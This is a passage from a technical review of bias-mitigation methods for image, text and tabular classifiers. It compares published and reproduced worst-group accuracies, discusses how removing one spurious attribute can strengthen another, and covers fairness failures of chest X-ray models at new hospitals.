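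SelecMix handles noise differently, by training only on mixtures and never on a suspected minority sample alone. Mixup is known to make networks more robust, and Hwang and colleagues found that SelecMix still outperformed earlier methods when they added wrong labels to the training data. They warn that the method could make a network rely more on the unwanted feature if that feature isn't the easier one to learn. Their test data was designed so that the unwanted feature was easier to learn.

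CHORD did better in one test of that kind. When Li and colleagues swapped the roles of hair colour and gender on CelebA, so that the network predicted gender, worst-group accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.0% without retuning.

### What guesses can't replace

All these methods find whatever makes a network fail, which may not be the attribute someone is worried about. Li and colleagues consider this an advantage, because people may record one attribute while the network relies on another. It is a weakness for a lender who has to treat men and women fairly, because if the network's largest errors come from age, the guessed split will follow age and the gap between men and women may remain.

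Checking for such a gap requires recorded attributes, at least for a sample. Some methods also need them earlier. Du and colleagues choose the confidence threshold for RNF's guesses by comparing fairness and accuracy on validation data, which requires knowing each person's group. Just Train Twice and AFR train without recorded attributes but, according to the CHORD paper, use them for validation.

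A team that has to record some attributes anyway could also train on them. Du and colleagues suggest having experts label a small share of the data and using those labels to improve the guesses for the rest. The small share may often be enough without guessing the rest. On Waterbirds, DFR needed recorded backgrounds only for the validation images and scored 92.9%, practically the same as CHORD's 93.1%.

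## Do the gains hold with several attributes and outside the benchmarks?

Most of the results so far involve one attribute and test data from the same source as the training data. The team that proposed a method often also ran the comparison. Under other conditions, some of the gains shrink and a few disappear.

### Published and reproduced scores

Deng and colleagues ran six training methods in their own code and listed the published scores next to their results. The table gives worst-group accuracy for recognising blond hair on CelebA, with the published score before each arrow and the reproduced score after it.

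| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 37.9% → 43.9% | 47.7% → 49.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 43.3% → 58.7% | 77.2% → 55.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 81.1% → 81.1% | 81.5% → 80.2% |
| DebiAN | 52.9% → 64.4% | – → 62.6% |
| DFR | 92.9% → 80.6% | 80.7% → 81.3% |
| Group DRO | 88.9% → 86.3% | 89.3% → 88.0% |

Just Train Twice and group DRO hold up well. For Learning from Failure, Deng and colleagues' score is 21 points below the published one on the larger network and 15 points above it on the smaller one. The two published scores are 34 points apart, while Deng and colleagues' two are less than three apart. Network size alone therefore probably doesn't explain the difference, and tuning may matter more.

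The 12-point shortfall for DFR looks partly like a copying error. Deng and colleagues attribute it to the larger network and different solver behind the published 92.9%, but Kirichenko and colleagues reported that figure for Waterbirds. Their CelebA result was 88.3%, or 80.7% when they took the balanced samples from the training data.

Results also depend on which saved version of a network, or *checkpoint*, a team tests. The team can pick the checkpoint with the best average accuracy on validation data or, if attributes are recorded, the one with the best worst-group accuracy. In one run of Just Train Twice with a strong centroid penalty, selecting by average accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy of zero, while selecting by worst-group accuracy gave 73.9%.

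Other settings can matter as much. With the centroid penalty at its usual weight, Learning from Failure averaged 61.7% over three runs on ResNet-18. The standard deviation was 2.3 points, so no run could have scored above about 65%. In an appendix, a single run with nominally the same method and penalty scored 82.8%. Checkpoint selection is unlikely to explain the difference, because the appendix run selected its checkpoint by average accuracy, which is normally the less favourable rule.

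Access to attribute labels also complicates the comparison. The centroid penalty uses the recorded attribute of every training sample, so adding it to Learning from Failure gives that method information it was designed to work without. Group DRO already has this information, and adding the penalty to it gains only 1.7 points on ResNet-18 and 0.5 on ResNet-50.

### Many methods under one protocol

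*FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2024) tried to remove such differences by running fairness methods with the same data preparation and training procedure, in 45,079 runs on 14 data sets. Five earlier papers had reported accuracies on Adult from about 68% to 85%. Labelling everyone a low earner gives an accuracy of about 75%.

The benchmark covers methods that add a fairness term or an adversary during training, but not RNF, contrastive training or projection. HSIC (Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion), a penalty on statistical dependence between predictions and the attribute, gave the best overall trade-off, though it did less well on images. Adversarial training gave scattered results, and increasing its weight didn't reliably make the classifier fairer. Du and colleagues had also found adversarial training unstable.

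Fairness scores were noisier than accuracy on both tabular data and images. Over ten runs of a standard network on the Adult dataset, the standard deviation was 0.3 points for accuracy and 3.1 points for the equalised-odds gap. If two methods were each run only a few times, a two-point difference between their gaps may therefore be due to chance.

Results on the much smaller German Credit data set are noisier still. With age as the attribute, Han and colleagues found an average parity gap of 12.2 points, with a standard deviation of 6.0. FairContrast's reported improvement on this data set started from a gap of 31.3 points, so either its baseline was unusually unfair or the two teams divided the ages differently.

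Han and colleagues also found data sets with too little bias to be useful for such tests, but this judgement depends on the measure. They rejected gender in a US employment data set, where the parity gap is only 0.6 points but the equalised-odds gap is 10.8 points, with a standard deviation of 0.2.

A shared protocol can't resolve every comparison, because methods are often designed for different goals. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) presents a benchmark that adapts to differences in when methods intervene, how they combine sensitive attributes, which notion of fairness they use and what kind of output they give.

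### Why removing one attribute can strengthen another

If a head relies on two attributes, removing one may make it rely more on the other. To see why, we can add a second attribute b, encoded as 3b, to the two-feature example. Like a, b agrees with the label 90% of the time, and a and b are independent among samples with the same label.

Least squares now gives the label's feature a weight of 0.18 and each attribute a weight of 0.4 in the score. If we balance the data on a alone, the head stops using a, but the weight of b rises to 0.588, which recreates the original problem with b in place of a.

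| Sample | Biased data | Balanced on a | Balanced on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attributes match the label | 100% | 99.9% | 84.1% |
| Only a conflicts | 84.1% | 99.9% | 84.1% |
| Only b conflicts | 84.1% | 11.1% | 84.1% |
| Both conflict | 0.03% | 11.1% | 84.1% |

Balancing on attribute a makes the classifier much worse for people with an unusual value of attribute b. It slightly helps people for whom both attributes are misleading, because only b now pushes the score the wrong way.

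In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), a different team from the one behind NSF and CHORD, found a similar pattern in real networks. They built the UrbanCars dataset by pasting cars and other objects, such as fire hydrants or cows, onto street and country backgrounds. The task is to distinguish urban cars, such as sedans, from country ones, such as trucks. In training, the background and the other object each match the car 95% of the time, so both mismatch the car in only 0.25% of images.

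The table shows how many points of accuracy each method loses on unusual images, compared with images distributed like the training data. A negative number means accuracy rose. "Equal-sized groups" means training on a subset with the same number of samples from every group.

| Attribute labels used | Method | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
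| Background | Group DRO | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Background | Equal-sized groups | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Background | DFR | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Object | Group DRO | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Object | Equal-sized groups | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Object | DFR | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
| Both | Group DRO | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Both | Equal-sized groups | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| Both | DFR | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |

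Every method that used labels for one attribute increased the loss from the other. With equal-sized groups based on the object, the loss from an unusual background rose to 60.2 points, about four times the loss with standard training. Still, the loss on images where both cues are misleading shrank in every case, as in the worked example.

Using both labels helps much more, but making the groups equal in size leaves only about 1% of the images, and accuracy on ordinary images falls from 97.6% to 71.1%. Each further attribute with a 95% match would make the smallest group another 20 times smaller. DFR is more accurate on ordinary images, at 89.7%, but still loses 45.2 points when both cues mislead, so retraining the last layer isn't always enough.

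Guessing the attributes is sensitive to training time. After one pass through the data, the standard network's predictions matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Just Train Twice uses the mistakes of such a briefly trained network, and its guesses captured one attribute at a time, with the choice depending on when training stopped. When Li and colleagues trained that network for one pass, the final classifier lost 8.1 points on unusual backgrounds and 13.3 on unusual objects. With two passes, it lost 23.3 points on unusual backgrounds and 5.3 on unusual objects.

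Adding a second cue can also reduce a network's reliance on the first. *MiMu* (2025) describes networks that rely heavily on backgrounds and only weakly on watermarks. When both cues were present, accuracy was between the results for each cue alone, because the networks relied less on the background. In the worked example, adding b likewise reduces the weight of a from 0.588 to 0.4.

Such cues also occur in unmanipulated data. In ImageNet, many photographs of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. When Li and colleagues put a similar watermark on every validation image, a standard ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training the last layer on images with altered textures made the model rely less on texture, but adding the watermark then raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. That difference is only three photographs, since ImageNet has 50 validation images per class,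 so UrbanCars gives stronger evidence that reducing reliance on one cue increases reliance on another.

Their remedy trains separate last layers for the original images and for each kind of altered image, such as those with swapped backgrounds. Another classifier estimates which alteration a new image resembles and weights the last layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, the accuracy losses fall to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, with 96.7% accuracy on ordinary images. The method needs no attribute labels, but someone has to know which cues to alter and how, which is easier for a pasted background than for gender in survey data.

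### Methods for several attributes

Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, remove several recorded attributes in two stages. Their method, Generalized Multi-Bias Mitigation (GMBM), first trains a separate encoder to recognise each attribute. Writing e_j for the output of the encoder for attribute j, the classification head receives

z′ = z + Σ α_j e_j

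where the weights α_j sum to 1 and are larger for attributes whose features resemble z. Since the added features already supply the attributes, the main encoder has less reason to learn them.

The second stage drops the added features and trains the main network further on z alone. For each attribute, it computes r_j, the part of e_j at right angles to z, and adds the penalty

Σ (gradient of the classification loss with respect to z · r_j)²

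This penalty discourages the loss from depending on the attribute directions. It doesn't guarantee invariance, although Dwivedi and colleagues describe the result as provable invariance. For a linear head with weights w and two classes, each term equals (p − t)²(w · r_j)², where p is the predicted probability of the first class and t is 1 or 0 for the true answer. If the head is 99% sure of the right answer, the first factor is 0.0001. The penalty therefore almost vanishes on bias-aligned samples that the attribute helps the head classify confidently.

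They tested the method on digits with two correlated colours, one for the digit and one for the background, and on predicting gender in CelebA with lipstick and heavy makeup as the bias attributes. The table gives accuracy after correcting for the imbalance. BAdd is an earlier method that also adds attribute features during training.

| Method | Digits, 90% match | Digits, 95% | Digits, 99% | Gender, by lipstick |
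|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 82.5% | 57.9% | 25.5% | 93.2% |
| Hong and Yang's two losses | 80.9% | 66.0% | 40.9% | 91.6% |
| EnD | 82.5% | 57.5% | 25.7% | 95.1% |
| FairKL | 87.6% | 61.6% | 42.0% | 82.7% |
| BAdd | 95.6% | 89.0% | 69.5% | 95.8% |
| GMBM | 96.1% | 91.5% | 74.6% | 96.7% |

In Barbano and colleagues' experiments with one colour and a 99% match, EnD reached 94.8% and FairKL 97.9%. The two-colour task is harder, but EnD no longer improves on standard training, and FairKL makes results clearly worse on CelebA. This may be because the methods were designed for one attribute or were poorly tuned. BAdd accounts for most of GMBM's advantage, so adding attribute features seems to matter more than the gradient penalty.

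In the abstract, Dwivedi and colleagues also claim better worst-group accuracy, but their tables give only averages over all groups or over bias-conflicting ones. On CelebA, their method barely reduces how much predictions exaggerate the links between gender and makeup, with the measure falling from 0.37 under standard training to 0.35. They acknowledge that gender and makeup remain partly entangled.

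Deng and colleagues extend the centroid penalty to two attributes by computing a penalty for each and averaging them. This table shows worst-group accuracy before and after adding the penalty. The CelebA task is to recognise smiles, with gender and age as the bias attributes.

| Training method | CelebA smiles | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 40.3% → 53.9% | 56.7% → 82.7% |
| Learning from Failure | 49.1% → 67.7% | 67.7% → 85.6% |
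| Just Train Twice | 62.7% → 69.3% | 56.7% → 60.1% |
| DFR | 73.9% → 75.7% | 78.1% → 83.9% |
| DebiAN | 46.9% → 58.4% | 63.7% → 79.6% |
| Group DRO | 55.7% → 68.3% | 74.1% → 87.5% |

The penalty helps in every row, but the UrbanCars figures may leave out the hardest case, where both background and object are unusual. Standard training scores 56.7% on UrbanCars, whereas Li and colleagues' standard network was right only 28.4% of the time in that case. Deng and colleagues may have defined the groups by one attribute at a time, since Li and colleagues' results give 55% to 57% when grouped that way. If so, the 26-point gain doesn't measure how accurate the network is when both attributes are unusual. The penalty also doesn't align the combinations of attributes.

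The smile results are also hard to compare with other work. In *FFB*, a standard network recognised smiles with 90% accuracy and a true-positive gap between men and women of 6.5 points. Deng and colleagues' worst-group accuracy of 40.3% suggests that they used a version of CelebA with a much stronger correlation. They also chose checkpoints for both two-attribute data sets by average accuracy, which may have disadvantaged group DRO.

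### Corrected models at new hospitals

Researchers created the correlations in UrbanCars, Waterbirds and the coloured digits. The correlations in Adult, the biographies and CelebA's hair colours were already in the data, but the test samples still came from the same collection as the training samples. The same is true of the CheXpert results for NSF and CHORD.

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested corrected models on chest X-rays from other hospitals. They trained 3,456 models on images from Boston, covering four diagnostic tasks, four attributes (age, race, sex, and race and sex combined) and six training methods, including resampling, group DRO and adversarial training. Their fairness gap is the difference between groups in how often a model makes the error most likely to delay treatment, such as telling an ill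 patient that nothing is wrong.

With standard training, the features encoded all four attributes, and the gap between age groups reached 30 points. Models that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the five cases the paper highlights. Judging from the reported p-values, each correlation was calculated from only about 24 to 34 models.

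Shen and colleagues had found almost no such correlation on text. The results may differ because their comparison included Gate, which takes the attribute as an input and still produces fair decisions, while none of the X-ray methods deliberately supplied the attribute. Another possibility is that adversarial training reduced both the encoding and the gap, without one causing the other.

On new images from the same source, group DRO and adversarial training could close the gaps with little loss of overall performance, but other measures got worse. In recognising X-rays with no disease, fairer models had larger differences between groups in *calibration*, meaning how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies.

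The gains in fairness often didn't carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues compared each model's fairness gap on the original Boston data with its gap on data from five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Overall performance carried over well, but among 16 combinations of task and attribute, the correlation between the two gaps was negative in five and below 0.5 in another three. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs with age as the attribute, but −0.50 for collapsed lungs with race and sex combined, which means the models that looked fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere on that task.

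A standard model trained on CheXpert wrongly cleared ill men and ill women at almost the same rate. On the Boston data, that rate rose by 0.8 points for men and 3.9 for women, opening a gap of 3.2 points. The change of data affected the two groups differently, and a correction fitted to the old data can't account for that.

Over 42 combinations of new data set, task and attribute, models whose features encoded the attribute least had smaller gaps on average, so choosing the model with the smallest original gap wasn't the best strategy. Adversarial training did best among the six methods. This gives some support to cleaning the encoder even when nobody plans to replace the head.

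The size of that advantage is more informative than the paper's p-values, one of which is about 10⁻⁹⁴. A rank test on 42 cases can't produce a p-value that small, so Yang and colleagues probably ran it on their 1,000 random resamples of those cases. Resampling adds no new evidence, and the 42 cases share many of the same models and images.

Models can also be less accurate at a new site. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 review, reports that specificity, the share of healthy patients a model correctly clears, fell by up to 24%. Any test of a fairness method at a new hospital has to separate such general losses from those that affect one group more than another.

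We can't tell from these results how RNF or contrastive training would perform, because Du and colleagues tested RNF, and Park and colleagues tested FSCL, on samples from the collections they had trained on. For averaging, the closest evidence under a natural change in the data is Teney and colleagues' result on yearbook portraits. Karvonen and Marks tested projection on real résumés but didn't study actual hiring decisions.

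The hospital study didn't test clinical use either, since Yang and colleagues analysed stored images and didn't follow doctors or patients. They also chose a separate decision threshold for each data set, which a hospital could do only if it had labelled images of its own. Of the five outside collections, only CheXpert records race, so the findings about race at new hospitals come from that collection alone.
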